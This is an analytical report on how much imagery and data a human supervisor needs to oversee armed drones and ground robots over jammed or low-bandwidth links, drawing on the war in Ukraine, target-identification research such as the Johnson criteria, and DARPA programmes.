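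These figures are more than twenty years old, and radios have improved a great deal since. CBO expected new radios to give the lowest levels of command more bandwidth than they needed by 2010, if the programme worked as planned. It also expected demand at division and corps to reach 10 to 30 times the supply, as drones and other new systems produced more data.

### Keeping video alive in Ukraine

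The war in Ukraine is the best recent test of video links under heavy jamming. Most drones there are teleoperated, so their crews need continuous video and notice immediately when it stops. Reporters usually record whether live video got through but seldom give a data rate.

A fibre-guided drone unrolls a glass cable behind it, which carries video and commands as light. Russia first used such drones in large numbers in August 2024, against the Ukrainian incursion into its Kursk region, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, which also gives a very clear picture.

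The drone has to carry the whole cable from the start. A standard coated fibre weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre, so 30 km weighs about 2 kg without the spool. UA.News' *SkyForce has introduced its new Cronus and Hera fiber-optic FPV drones* describes two Ukrainian models. One of them, the Hera, can lift up to 3 kg and has 30 km of cable. It cruises at 60 km/h and stays up for 28 minutes, enough to fly 28 km. If it flies that far, it has no time left to circle while somebody thinks about the target. The Atlantic Council mentions another Ukrainian drone with a longer range, about 40 km. In Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, says Russian drones have had a range of up to 50 km since late 2025.

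Verzun reports in *Ukraine to simplify use of fiber-optic drones on front line* that drone operators often took three to five ground stations to their positions because the systems were incompatible. Ukraine began testing a common station in April 2026.

Fibre has also become expensive. Its price rose from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which relays the Financial Times, and 30 km of cable for one drone can cost nearly $1,000. China makes more than half of the world's fibre. Russia buys in bulk directly from Chinese suppliers, while Ukraine's many manufacturers go through intermediaries. The same article cites an estimate that drones could use 146 million km of fibre in 2026. The estimate looks high, because it equals about 22 km for each of the 6.5 million small attack drones the article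 says the two countries plan to build, and many of those will use radio.

**Mobile networks.** A 4G modem is light and cheap, uses little power, and can connect through existing masts behind enemy lines. Help Net Security's *Public mobile networks are being weaponized for combat drone operations* summarises the telecoms security company Enea's review of about 30 drones. In late 2023, Russian long-range drones were using 4G modems and local SIM cards to report their positions. By early 2024 some were sending video, and later that year small attack drones were reportedly receiving commands over mobile networks. One drone carried two 4G modems and a 2G modem, presumably so that it could switch to another if one failed.

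On 1 June 2025, more than 100 Ukrainian drones attacked five airfields inside Russia and sent back images over Russian mobile networks. Russia responded by shutting down mobile service in the affected regions more often. A country can cut such a link on its own territory, but its citizens lose their connection too.

**Satellites.** Starlink lets a drone send live video far beyond the radio horizon. In early 2026 Russia began fitting its strike drones with Starlink terminals. Ukraine had until then been able to disrupt the drones' navigation, but a live connection let operators steer past the disruption, as The Counteroffensive's *How Elon's satellites nearly led to Ukrainian disaster* explains. Ukraine appealed to SpaceX, and within a week terminals in Ukraine lost their connection whenever they moved faster than 72 km/h, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a Greek account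 based on reporting by the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka.

Ukraine's own drones kept using Starshield, the military version of the service. On the night of 14 October 2026, crews began to lose contact with them because Starshield now cut out above 160 km/h. Nobody had warned the units, and they lost drones worth millions of dollars before the restriction ended a week later. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that SpaceX's owner Elon Musk ordered the October limit during a political dispute between Washington and Kyiv.

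Ukrainian units said the limit returned on 10 November. 24hod.sk's *Výpadky Muskovej satelitnej siete komplikujú zostreľovanie ruských dronov* (2026) reports that SpaceX denied making any change. The cause is in dispute, but pilots, the president and his technology adviser all described the same fault at about the same speed. Pilots told Mint that slower drones were easier to shoot down and that they now needed more drones for each target. Interceptor drones could no longer catch jet-powered Russian drones.

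A military link also depends on the provider's consent, which Shannon's formula does not account for. The satellites could carry the video at 170 km/h, but an armed force cannot count on having access to them. The substitutes are weaker. Mint reports that the European network OneWeb has far fewer satellites and more expensive terminals, and that the Israeli provider HiSKY needs specialists present during a mission. Switching a drone to another system often means sending it back to the factory.

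**Relays.** On 17 November 2026 Ukraine attacked the Crimean Bridge and brought down part of it. Meduza's *Ukraine carried out Crimean Bridge strike without Starlink* (2026) reports that an officer who took part told The Times the operation used neither Starlink nor Starshield. Drones carrying radio equipment, called "flying modems", relayed the signals instead. UNN's *Ukraine struck the Crimean Bridge without Starlink using flying modems*, citing the Financial Times, puts the network's reach at 400 to 600 km. By the horizon formula, two relays at 1,000 metres have line of sight across about 260 km, so a short chain would be enough to cover that distance.

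The relays let pilots steer Flamingo cruise missiles around Russian air defences by live video. Before, crews had to program the coordinates and leave the missile to its autopilot, and the defences shot it down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine deploys homemade 'flying modems' in daring drone attack*. The missile flies at about 590 miles per hour, or 260 metres per second, so if the video is half a second old, the missile is 130 metres ahead of where the pilot sees it. Mint reports that relay networks in general need expensive equipment and that their video often lags badly.

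Mint's sources also say that some of the weapons in the attack used HiSKY. They and the officer could both be right, since Ukraine fired several kinds of missile and drone that night, but Ukraine may still have relied partly on foreign satellites. Russia is building its own relay networks with Geran and Gerbera drones. Much of that equipment comes from Chinese companies, according to Ukrainian analysts cited in 24hod.sk's *Kyjev pri útoku na Krymský most obišiel Starlink* (2026).

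## What a supervisor needs to see

How good a link has to be depends on what the supervisor needs to find out. For the drone over the road, she needs to know whether the drone is working properly, what the object under the trees is, who or what is near it, and what is happening there over time.

To check that the drone is working, the supervisor mostly needs to know its position, speed, battery charge, the state of its sensors, and what it is about to do. This information fits into a short text. But the drone calculates its own position, so if an enemy feeds it false satellite-navigation signals, it can report a wrong position with no sign of trouble. A picture of the ground helps her catch the error, for example when the map shows a road junction at the reported position but the picture shows only forest.

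The supervisor needs a sharp picture of a small area to identify the object. She also needs a wider view to find out who is near it, though people only have to be noticeable in that view. With a fixed number of pixels, a sharper picture covers a smaller area. If the camera zooms in by a factor of ten, each pixel covers a tenth of the width it did before, and the picture covers a hundredth of the ground.

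To follow what is happening, a supervisor needs either video or several stills with known times. How many stills she needs depends on how quickly the scene can change.

### The Johnson criteria

The best-known rule for how much detail an observer needs dates from 1958. John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, had people look at scale models of military vehicles through image intensifiers, which amplify faint light. *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited* (Leachtenauer, 2003) describes the procedure. Johnson increased the distance until the observers could barely identify the vehicle, recognise its type, or detect it. He put a pattern of dark and light bars in the same view and made the bars finer until the observers could only just tell them apart. He worked out how many pairs of bars would fit across the vehicle's smallest visible dimension, which is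 usually its height when seen from the side.

One dark bar and one light bar make a cycle. A digital picture needs at least two pixels to show a cycle, so doubling Johnson's figures gives the minimum number of pixels. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists the number of cycles at which a group of observers succeeds half the time. The last two columns convert these figures for a vehicle 3 metres high.

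| Task | What the observer can tell | Cycles | Pixels over the height | Width of one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something of military interest is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 2 | 150 cm |
| Orientation | Which way it points | 1.4 ± 0.35 | 3 | 107 cm |
| Recognition | It is a tank, or a jeep | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 8 | 38 cm |
| Identification | Which model it is | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 13 | 23 cm |

Telling a rocket launcher from a timber lorry falls between recognition and identification, since both are trucks. Under the stricter standard, identification, a vehicle 12 metres long and 3 metres high needs to be about 51 pixels long and 13 high. That is roughly 660 pixels, compared with about two million in a high-definition frame.

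A success rate of 50% is far too low for a decision to kill. In 1974 Johnson and a colleague published a formula for other success rates. If *N* is the number of cycles across the target, *N*₅₀ is the number for 50% success, and *r* = *N*/*N*₅₀, then the probability of success is

*P* = *r*ᴱ / (1 + *r*ᴱ), where *E* = 2.7 + 0.7*r*.

With half of the *N*₅₀ cycles, the success rate is only 11%, and with twice *N*₅₀ it is 94%. A 90% rate takes 1.75 times *N*₅₀, or about 22 pixels over the height of the vehicle, each covering 13 centimetres. For 99%, the formula gives 35 pixels. These figures depend heavily on the exponent, for which researchers have used several values. With a constant exponent of 1.73, which Leachtenauer also lists, 90% success takes 3.56 times *N*₅₀, or 46 pixels.

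Two pixels per cycle is also optimistic, because a bar can fall across the boundary between two pixels and blur into its neighbour. A researcher named Erickson estimated from television experiments that a cycle takes three scan lines. At that rate, a 50% chance of identification requires 19 pixels instead of 13.

### Why some vehicles need many more pixels

Most of the experiments behind these figures showed vehicles from the side or at a slant, where observers can tell much from the outline. Drones often view vehicles from above. Leachtenauer reviews an experiment in which observers saw 20 vehicles, ten of them tanks, from directly overhead. They needed between 30 and more than 45 lines across a vehicle to do well, because they had to rely on details inside the outline. For a truck 2.5 metres wide, 45 lines means pixels of less than 6 centimetres. The ARGUS-IS camera has pixels of 15 centimetres,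 so it puts about 17 across such a truck, which is more than Johnson's figure for identification but much too few for this task.

Similar vehicles are also harder to tell apart than different ones. In another experiment in the same review, observers identified vehicles in photographs taken at an angle, with success rates ranging from 30% for one vehicle to 93% for another. For aircraft seen from above, identification required between 3 and 44 lines. Leachtenauer concludes that the overall size of an object matters less than the size of the features that distinguish it from the alternatives. Each feature needs at least one line across it, or two if the camera divides the picture into pixels.

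Suppose the launcher carries rocket tubes 30 centimetres thick. By this rule, pixels of 15 to 30 centimetres would show the supervisor a row of long cylinders on the back of a truck. But logs can be just as thick, so to tell the launcher from a logging truck she would have to look for other details, such as the even ends of the tubes or the jacks that steady a launcher when it fires. The trees may cover those parts.

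*The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004), an Army laboratory report, makes the same point with tanks from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had Soviet-built T72 tanks. Egypt, an American ally in that war, had both the similar-looking Soviet T62 and the very different American M60. The distance at which a soldier could reliably identify a T72 therefore depended on which tank the Egyptians were using. When the laboratory removed three easily confused vehicles from a set of twelve, observers identified the rest from farther away.

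The number of pixels needed to identify a rocket launcher depends on what else might be on the road. It may be low if the only other traffic is passenger cars, and high if the enemy builds decoys.

Detection also depends on the background and the observer. Sjaardema and colleagues cite an experiment in which detecting a target took 0.5 cycles in a plain scene and 2.5 in a cluttered one. In another comparison, military observers tended to react to anything that looked like a target, while civilians waited until they were certain. The military habit could be more dangerous in a supervisor whose job is to catch the detector's mistakes.

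The picture also has to be large enough on the screen. Leachtenauer finds that each line should cover one to two minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree) at the observer's eye, which is about 0.15 to 0.3 millimetres at a reading distance of 50 centimetres. The pixels of a good phone screen are less than half the smaller size, so a supervisor with a handheld display has to enlarge the picture to use all the detail the link delivers.

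### Later measures of image quality

Johnson's method rates a camera by the finest bars an observer can see through it. Two cameras can therefore get the same rating even though one shows coarser details much more clearly, which helps people identify vehicles. The method also fails to predict how much sharpening edges with software helps, and it tends to overestimate how well observers will do with noisy pictures.

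The targeting task performance (TTP) metric, which the Army's night-vision laboratory developed to replace it, counts details of every size. It compares the target's contrast with its background, *C*, with the lowest contrast an observer using that camera and screen could see at each level of fineness *f*. Engineers call this lowest contrast the contrast threshold function, CTF(*f*). The metric is

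TTP = ∫ √(*C* / CTF(*f*)) d*f*,

taken over all the levels of fineness at which the target's contrast exceeds the threshold. The square root limits the credit for contrast that is already easy to see. Multiplying the result by the target's size and dividing by its distance gives a value *V*, which plays the role of Johnson's *N*.

*V*₅₀, the value at which observers succeed half the time, has to be measured in experiments with a particular set of targets. *Guidance on methods and parameters for Army target acquisition models* (Teaney, Reynolds and O'Connor, 2007) describes how the laboratory runs them. The success curve is flatter than Johnson's, and reaching 90% takes about 2.75 times *V*₅₀. With a given camera in clear air, an observer who is right half the time at 10 kilometres would have to be within about 3.6 kilometres to be right 90% of the time, compared with 5.7 kilometres on Johnson's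 curve.

Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, report that the TTP metric predicted both recognition and identification better than Johnson's criteria. They were testing their own metric, but the Army has since adopted it widely. According to Hixson, Miller and Mazz (2017), in *Current target acquisition methodology in force on force simulations*, the Army's combat simulations now use it for all imaging sensors, with new criteria for people and for urban settings.

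Both methods predict a group's average score, which in the Army's twelve-vehicle tests is taken over all observers and all vehicles. A 90% average can therefore include both a vehicle that everybody recognises and one that people misidentify a third of the time.

Analysts of aerial and satellite pictures use a different measure, the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which rates a picture from 0 to 9 by the tasks an analyst could perform with it. At level 6, an analyst could make out the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck, and at level 9, read the truck's registration number. Halving the pixel width raises the rating by about one level, everything else being equal. A rating is more useful than a pixel count for specifying what a robot should send, because it describes the finished picture, including damage from blur, noise and compression.

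Compression can make even a high-resolution picture much less useful. Sjaardema and colleagues cite work that models its effect on observers as additional blur, which seems to be especially harmful. In a 1981 experiment with 250 military scenes, Air Force photo interpreters rated how usable the pictures were, and adding blur to a noisy picture lowered their ratings far more than adding noise to a blurred one. Software on the supervisor's side may not compensate for this loss. In a 2008 test, raising the contrast of the pictures did not significantly improve recognition, probably because the critical features were already missing.

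### Sharp pictures or frequent ones

A link with a fixed data rate can deliver sharper pictures or more frequent ones. Fifteen frames of 320 by 240 pixels contain as many pixels in total as one frame of about 1,240 by 930, so the link could send either set each second if the data depended only on the pixel count. A vehicle 6 pixels high in the small frames would be 23 pixels high in the large one, which raises the chance of identifying it from 9% to 91% on Johnson's curve. The actual advantage is smaller because consecutive video frames are so similar that they compress better than separate stills.

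In *Bandwidth allocation in a military teleoperation task*, Fisher, McDermott and Fagan (2009) let people driving a robot by video choose between higher resolution and a higher frame rate. The participants had to navigate a course, find targets and decide whether tanks were friendly or hostile. They tended to choose high resolution with a low frame rate, and they switched settings as little as possible. They identified targets fastest on courses driven at the highest resolution and lowest frame rate, but the settings made no other difference.

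The result is only weak evidence that sharp pictures help. The participants chose their own settings, so those who preferred high resolution may have been quicker at identifying tanks anyway. The comparison of colour with greyscale is more convincing because the experimenters controlled it. With colour, the participants finished the course sooner and decided faster whether a tank was friend or enemy.

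There is much more evidence on frame rate. Chen and Thropp (2007), in *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance*, surveyed more than 50 studies and found strong support for a threshold of around 15 frames a second in many tasks. Performance was often still acceptable at about 10. Viewers found video watchable at 5, though they generally preferred 15 or more. These limits vary with the task, the display and the user's experience.

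Reddy (1997), in *The Effects of Low Frame Rate on a Measure for User Performance*, tested people below that range, on a simple heading task in a virtual environment on a desktop screen, at 2.3 to 14.2 frames a second. They were significantly slower and less accurate at 2.3 frames a second than at 11.5. Performance improved with frame rate along a smooth curve that levelled off at higher rates, so a supervisor whose video drops from 15 frames a second to 12 loses a little performance but can still do the job.

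Most of this evidence is old, and much of it comes from tasks unlike reviewing an attack. Kim and Kirollos (2026), who reviewed frame rates in flight simulation, still call for more rigorous research on how frame rate, resolution and display lag affect pilot training.

A search experiment comes closer to a supervisor's work. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search*, had people look for victims with teams of 4, 8 or 12 robots. Some watched streaming video, and others looked through imagery the robots had already recorded. Streaming gave a slight advantage in marking victims' locations, but overall performance was very similar. However, the victims did not move, so old images still showed their correct locations. Relying on recorded imagery could fail badly with people who walk about.

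### Driving a robot and checking a parked vehicle

Driving by video needs a continuous stream because each picture is soon out of date. A ground robot at 36 km/h covers 10 metres a second. At 15 frames a second it moves 67 centimetres between pictures, and at 2.3 frames a second it moves more than 4 metres. Latency adds to this distance, however sharp the pictures are. If pictures and steering commands each take a quarter of a second to arrive, the robot travels 5 metres before a correction begins, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts.

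Pace, Cogan and colleagues (2014), in *Technologies for low-bandwidth high-latency unmanned ground vehicle control*, describe a robot that builds a detailed three-dimensional model of its surroundings and sends the driver a condensed version. This lowers the data rate, but they warn that driving still fails if the link keeps getting worse.

Another remedy is to have the person do less of the driving. *BLAST* (Baker and Batavia, 2016) describes a system in which the operator edits the vehicle's planned path and the vehicle avoids obstacles by itself. Baker and Batavia used it to control a vehicle nearly 1,500 miles away over a cellular link.

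A robot that drives itself may still need occasional help. The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), which summarises a 2004 workshop, reports on 600 kilometres of test runs by experimental Army vehicles. The vehicles drove autonomously for 93% of the distance at one site and 96% at another, but for only about 88% of the time. Each human intervention lasted 1 to 3 minutes. The supervisor does not need driving video most of the time, but she cannot choose when she will need it. If the robot gets stuck among trees or in a ravine, she may need it where radio reception is worst.

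A parked vehicle looks the same in a picture half a second or ten seconds old, so latency hardly affects whether the supervisor can identify it. One sharp still image may be enough, and a link too slow for driving could deliver it. The image shows what was there when the camera took it, so it needs a time stamp, and the supervisor needs some assurance that the drone is still aiming at the same vehicle.

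Sometimes she needs a second still from another angle. A higher resolution won't show her what is behind the leaves, but the drone can fly to where there is a gap in them. Sjaardema and colleagues cite research in which correct identification of the same aircraft varied by as much as 60% with the viewing angle. A side view that shows both the cab and the load could help her more than a much sharper picture from directly overhead.

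A thermal camera can show whether a vehicle's engine and wheels are warm, which a sharper daylight picture cannot. If they are, the vehicle has probably moved recently and is less likely to be a wreck or a simple decoy. But thermal pictures leave out paint and markings, and they can be harder to read. Which sensor is better for identification depends on the target. In *Fifty-percent probability of identification (N50) comparison for targets* (O'Connor, Driggers and colleagues, 2003), observers viewed twelve vehicles from twelve angles, with increasing blur. They needed 7.5 cycles for 50% identification in visible light and 11.5 in infrared. Another study found the opposite for small boats, with 4.0 cycles in visible light and 2.8 in one of the infrared bands.

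### Where a still picture fails

More pixels help a supervisor tell whether a person is holding a tool or a weapon, up to a point. In *Probability of identification of small hand-held objects for electro-optic forward-looking infrared systems* (2006), Moyer, Hixson and colleagues tested observers on 12 objects that people hold or use in one hand, from harmless to potentially lethal. They used visible and infrared pictures from 12 angles to measure how much detail observers needed to identify the objects.

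To recognise an assault rifle by its magazine, the supervisor would need, by a rough calculation, pixels 1.5 to 3 centimetres wide, roughly a tenth as wide as those for identifying the vehicle. The magazine is about 6 centimetres wide, and experiments with aerial photographs suggest that a distinguishing feature should be one to two cycles wide, or two to four pixels. At 2 centimetres per pixel, a high-definition frame covers only 38 metres by 22. The person's body can also hide the object, especially from above.

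A few seconds of video can settle some of these cases, even if the pictures are not much sharper. A man who repeatedly swings a long object at a log is using an axe, even if the axe is only a blurred line in each frame. Three or four frames a second should be enough to show the swing. But a man who stands still with a long object on his shoulder looks much the same in a video as in a single frame.

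A supervisor cannot tell who a person is just from what he is carrying. A farmer may carry a rifle to protect his animals, and a soldier may carry a spade to dig a trench. A higher-resolution camera does not solve this problem. The supervisor needs context, such as where the person came from, whom he is with and whether there is fighting nearby. Some of this can come from earlier video, and some only from other people's reports.

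The laws of war forbid attacking someone who clearly shows an intention to surrender. In a single still, a man with his arms raised may be surrendering, waving to a comrade or about to throw a grenade, and a man lying on the ground may be wounded or taking aim. A sharper still can show whether a man's hands are empty. A sequence of images can also show that he put down a rifle, raised his hands and kept them up as the drone came closer.

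Surrender is also when an old picture does the most harm. A fighter who is aiming a rifle when the drone takes a still can drop the weapon two seconds later. If the still takes ten seconds to arrive and the supervisor takes five to decide, he may have surrendered 13 seconds before her decision. To protect him, she needs fresh pictures for as long as she can still stop the attack. Once she knows whom she is looking at, the pictures can be low-resolution, since raised arms are much larger than a rifle's magazine.

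What a supervisor can see also depends on the sensor. A white cloth stands out in a colour picture but may be nearly invisible in a thermal one, which shows temperature instead of colour. If a drone sends only thermal images at night, its supervisor could miss a white flag, the most familiar sign of surrender.

If the drone sends a close-up of the vehicle, a child 15 metres away will be outside the frame, and the supervisor will need a wider picture, rather than a sharper one, to see the child. By Johnson's figure for detection, a person half a metre wide has a 50% chance of being noticed when each pixel covers about 25 centimetres, and a 90% chance when each covers about 14. At 14 centimetres per pixel, a high-definition frame covers roughly 270 metres by 150. The supervisor could therefore use two pictures, a narrow one to identify the vehicle and a wide one to look for people.

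Those figures assume little clutter. If a cluttered scene takes five times as many cycles, as in the experiment that Sjaardema and colleagues cite, each pixel can cover only about 3 centimetres, and the frame covers only 54 metres by 30. Army modellers traditionally assume that a moving target needs two thirds as many cycles as a stationary one, so a person walking between trees should be easier to spot in video than in a still.

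People can also walk into the area after the picture is taken. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 90 metres in a minute, so a wide still that showed nobody a minute ago can rule out a bystander beside the vehicle only if it covered at least 90 metres in every direction. For a picture ten seconds old, that distance is 15 metres.

An overhead image won't show someone asleep in a vehicle's cab or in a house beside the road, whatever its resolution. The supervisor can learn about them only from what somebody saw earlier, such as a driver climbing into the cab and not coming out.

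## Sending less data for review

The drone may have filmed the driver climbing into the cab, but the supervisor learns about him only if the drone sends that footage. A low-bandwidth link can carry very little of what the drone films. Engineers have several ways to choose what to leave out, and some leave far more of the supervisor's judgement to the robot than others.

Suppose the link carries 50 kb/s. The drone needs about a minute to reach the vehicle under the trees, and in that time it can send 3,000 kb.

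| What the drone sends | Size | Time to send | Number per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label with position | 1 kb | 0.02 s | 3,000 |
| Image chip, 128 × 128 pixels at 1 bit per pixel | 16.4 kb | 0.33 s | 183 |
| Small still picture | 100 kb | 2 s | 30 |
| Compressed high-definition picture | 2,500 kb | 50 s | 1 |
| Ten seconds of 2 Mb/s video | 20,000 kb | 400 s | 0 |

The link is too slow for video, since it can send only 1.5 seconds of footage in a minute. The high-definition picture would arrive ten seconds before the strike, leaving the supervisor very little time to study it and answer. Labels and image chips fit easily, but software on the drone has to choose them first.

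### From compression to labels

Of the ways to send less data, video compression leaves the most judgement to the supervisor. An encoder on the drone predicts each small block of a frame from the previous frame, sends only the differences, and drops the finest variations in brightness and colour. Cutting a high-definition camera's output from 1.5 Gb/s to 2 Mb/s reduces the data by a factor of 750. The encoder applies the same rules everywhere, so it blurs both leaves and the ends of rocket tubes, but the supervisor can usually see that the picture is blurred.

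A lower frame rate loses whatever happens between frames. At one picture every two seconds, a fighter can drop his rifle unseen. But because the frames are taken at fixed intervals, no software has to work out which moments matter.

Region-of-interest coding keeps one part of the picture sharp and sends the rest coarsely or not at all. On ARGUS-IS, people on the ground choose the sharp regions, but on a drone that has a minute to act, software would usually choose them. If the software keeps a sixteenth of a high-definition picture sharp and covers the whole scene with pixels eight times as wide, the picture takes about 4 seconds to send instead of 50. If the sharp pixels are 14 centimetres wide, the coarse ones are more than a metre wide, and a person standing outside the sharp region would not be visible.

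With image chips, the onboard detector decides what counts as an object. A chip of 128 by 128 pixels, each covering 13 centimetres, shows a square about 17 metres on each side. The whole vehicle fits into it, with enough detail for a 90% chance of identification on Johnson's curve. So a chip that takes a third of a second to send can be better evidence about the vehicle than a larger picture with coarser pixels, though it shows hardly anything of the surroundings.

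Maps and labels contain no pictures. *Rapid and High-Fidelity Subsurface Exploration with Multiple Aerial Robots* (2020) compares how much data different kinds of cave map need, and assumes links of 0.1 to 0.25 Mb/s for a robot 20 to 25 metres underground. Such a map can help a supervisor send a robot down the right passage, but the supervisor could not use it to tell a sleeping soldier from a sleeping farmer, because both would appear as a bump in the floor.

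A commercial system that relies mostly on labels appeared in 2025. Defense One's *L3 unveils new low-bandwidth, high-autonomy drone swarm tech* describes software from the American company L3Harris that lets one operator direct many drones. The messages between operator and swarm are about the size of a text message. A standard 160-character text has 1,120 bits, close to the 1 kb label in the table. The operator draws a search area on a map, the drones divide the work among themselves, and the display shows what they are about to do. L3Harris says the system has an emergency stop and will not typically send video. An operator could therefore stop a swarm whose plan looked wrong, but would usually have no picture to check whether the drones had correctly identified a "launcher".

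Sending data only on request leaves the supervisor dependent on the robot's summary, even though she seems to make the judgement herself. The robot sends a short summary, keeps its pictures, and transmits one when she asks. If the link adds a quarter of a second each way, a 100 kb picture reaches her 2.5 seconds after her request. But she has only the summary to help her decide whether to ask. If it leaves out a person beside the road, she has no reason to ask for a picture of the verge.

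Many robots combine these methods and switch between them as the link changes. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) describes robots that can first reduce the quality and frame rate of their video, then send fewer status reports, and finally send only their position.

The order in which data is sent also matters. In tests described in *ACHORD* (2022), robots that had lost contact built up long queues of data, and the link was still congested after it came back. A fresh picture of the vehicle is useless if it is queued behind ten minutes of old map data. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) reports that controlling the order and priority of messages became more important as the amount of data for the base station grew.

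### CODE and its 50 kb/s ceiling

The figure of 50 kb/s comes from CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a programme in which DARPA developed software for existing drones. Most military drones at the time needed their own pilot and sensor operator, plus numerous analysts. DARPA's programme summary, *CODE*, describes the aim as having one person supervise a whole group, even where an enemy disrupts communications. The drones would keep assessing their own condition and surroundings and recommend joint actions. A mission supervisor could change the mission and would approve or disapprove the recommended actions, so control of those actions would be human-in-the-loop for as long as the link worked.

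The defence journalist Kelsey Atherton quotes Scharre as saying that, under the technical specifications, developers could count on no more than 50 kb/s back to the human commander. Scharre compared this to a 1990s modem and thought the drones could send snapshots of military objects "maybe every other second". At that rate each snapshot would be 100 kb, the same size as the small still in the table. He did not say whether each aircraft would have 50 kb/s or the whole group would share it. Six aircraft sharing it could each send a snapshot every 12 seconds, and thirty could each send one a minute.

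DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports on three weeks of ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Up to six real and 24 virtual drones stood in for strike aircraft. A human commander gave them objectives and supervised them at first. The testers then cut off their communications and satellite navigation for extended periods. Without live human direction, the drones continued to search for and engage targets, including ones that appeared unexpectedly, behind simulated air defences.

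In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigershark drones made four runs against virtual targets and threats, again with communications offline part of the time. According to DARPA (2019), a drone that lost contact would previously have returned to its last programmed mission, whereas CODE drones shared information and adapted to what they met. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for. DARPA reports up to 14 virtual aircraft, but Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success* reports 24, a figure perhaps carried over from the earlier tests.

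Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory, built the test network, which let a test director cut communications with a software switch. The flights therefore showed how the drones behaved after losing the link, but not how long a real radio would keep working under jamming.

Neither DARPA nor Johns Hopkins APL reports how many engagements were mistaken, or how well a supervisor could judge a recommendation from pictures sent over a 50 kb/s link. Even if a group of drones does very well with no link, that doesn't show whether a person could catch its mistakes from a snapshot every two seconds. DARPA ended its part in the programme in 2019 and passed the software to the Navy.

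### Bursts and thumbnails for a platoon

The US Army's AISUM (AI for Small Unit Maneuver) uses a separate layer of software between a platoon and its robots to select what the soldiers need to see. In Breaking Defense's *Army robotics official* (2022), Ted Maciuba, a deputy director at Army Futures Command, explains that the software makes this selection automatically. It bases the selection on what the platoon's robots find and on information from higher headquarters.

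The robots send short bursts instead of full-motion video. When they find something "militarily interesting", they transmit it, and the software adds a thumbnail at the right position on a map. Maciuba calls the result a synthetic view and says the Army "cannot afford the bandwidth to build a real-world view".

A thumbnail is an image chip with coordinates, and even slow radios can carry it. At the 15 kb/s that CBO gave for a platoon in 2003, a 16.4 kb chip would arrive in just over a second. Empty parts of the map are harder to interpret, because they can mean that a robot searched the area and found nothing, that a detector missed something there, or that no robot has been near it.

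The software could at least mark which ground the robots have searched. A square kilometre contains 10,000 squares of 10 by 10 metres, so marking each with one bit takes 10 kb, less than a single chip. The marks would keep soldiers from mistaking unsearched ground for empty ground, though they would not reveal an object the robots had missed.

When Maciuba described AISUM, people still drove most Army robots remotely. He expected the shift to more autonomy to take four to five years, so his account is mainly evidence of what the Army wanted.

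### Thin links in two robot competitions

Two DARPA competitions offer firmer results, because the teams published what they sent and how they scored. In the June 2015 final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, each robot had an hour for eight disaster-response tasks, such as driving a car, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. DARPA limited commands to the robot to 9.6 kb/s throughout. Once the robot was indoors, DARPA also limited the link back to the operators to 9.6 kb/s, apart from one-second bursts of 300 Mb/s that became more frequent as the run went on.

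*NimbRo Rescue* (Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues, 2018) describes how a University of Bonn team divided its data between two channels. The team sent the data that changed quickly over the slower channel, in one message a second.

| Content of each message | Bits |
|---|---|
| Camera picture, 160 × 120 pixels | 6,000 |
| Positions of the joints | 736 |
| Condition of the robot's base | 472 |
| Outline points around the hand and nearby objects | 250 |
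| Position and orientation of the robot | 136 |
| Loudness at the right hand | 8 |
| Total | 7,602 |

The picture had about 0.3 bits per pixel, and the operators chose which camera it came from. They could tell from eight bits of loudness data whether the robot had switched on its drill. Video encoders normally send an occasional complete frame, which is much larger than the others and would have held up the slow channel. The team instead used an encoding method that refreshes part of the picture in every frame, so it could set a hard limit on the size of each frame.

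The team waited for the bursts to send sharper pictures from all seven cameras and data about stationary things, such as the three-dimensional map of the surroundings. The bursts ran at 200 Mb/s, so one second carried as much data as the slow channel carries in almost six hours.

The robot completed seven of the eight tasks in 34 minutes, faster than any other team that completed seven, and came fourth overall. It completed four of the seven indoors, over the restricted link. A crew of two main operators and seven assistants teleoperated the robot, which made few decisions itself. In a second run it got stuck in debris, and Schwarz and colleagues concluded that the operators lacked a good enough view of the situation. The course was also mostly static, so an old map stayed accurate.

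The Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021, was closer to a supervisor's work because one person had to direct all of a team's robots. In the final, the robots searched an underground course for 40 objects, including backpacks, drills and dummies representing survivors. A team scored a point for each report that named an object correctly and placed it within 5 metres of its true position.

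*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes how the winning team limited what its robots sent to their human supervisor. The detector on each legged robot examined pictures from four colour cameras three times a second, or up to 43,200 pictures an hour. It combined repeated sightings of an object and, once its confidence was high enough, sent one report with a label, a position and a marked picture. The supervisor could accept the report, reject it or change the label. The robots were always allowed to send reports, maps and status messages over the network, but only the robot he had selected could send him a camera stream.

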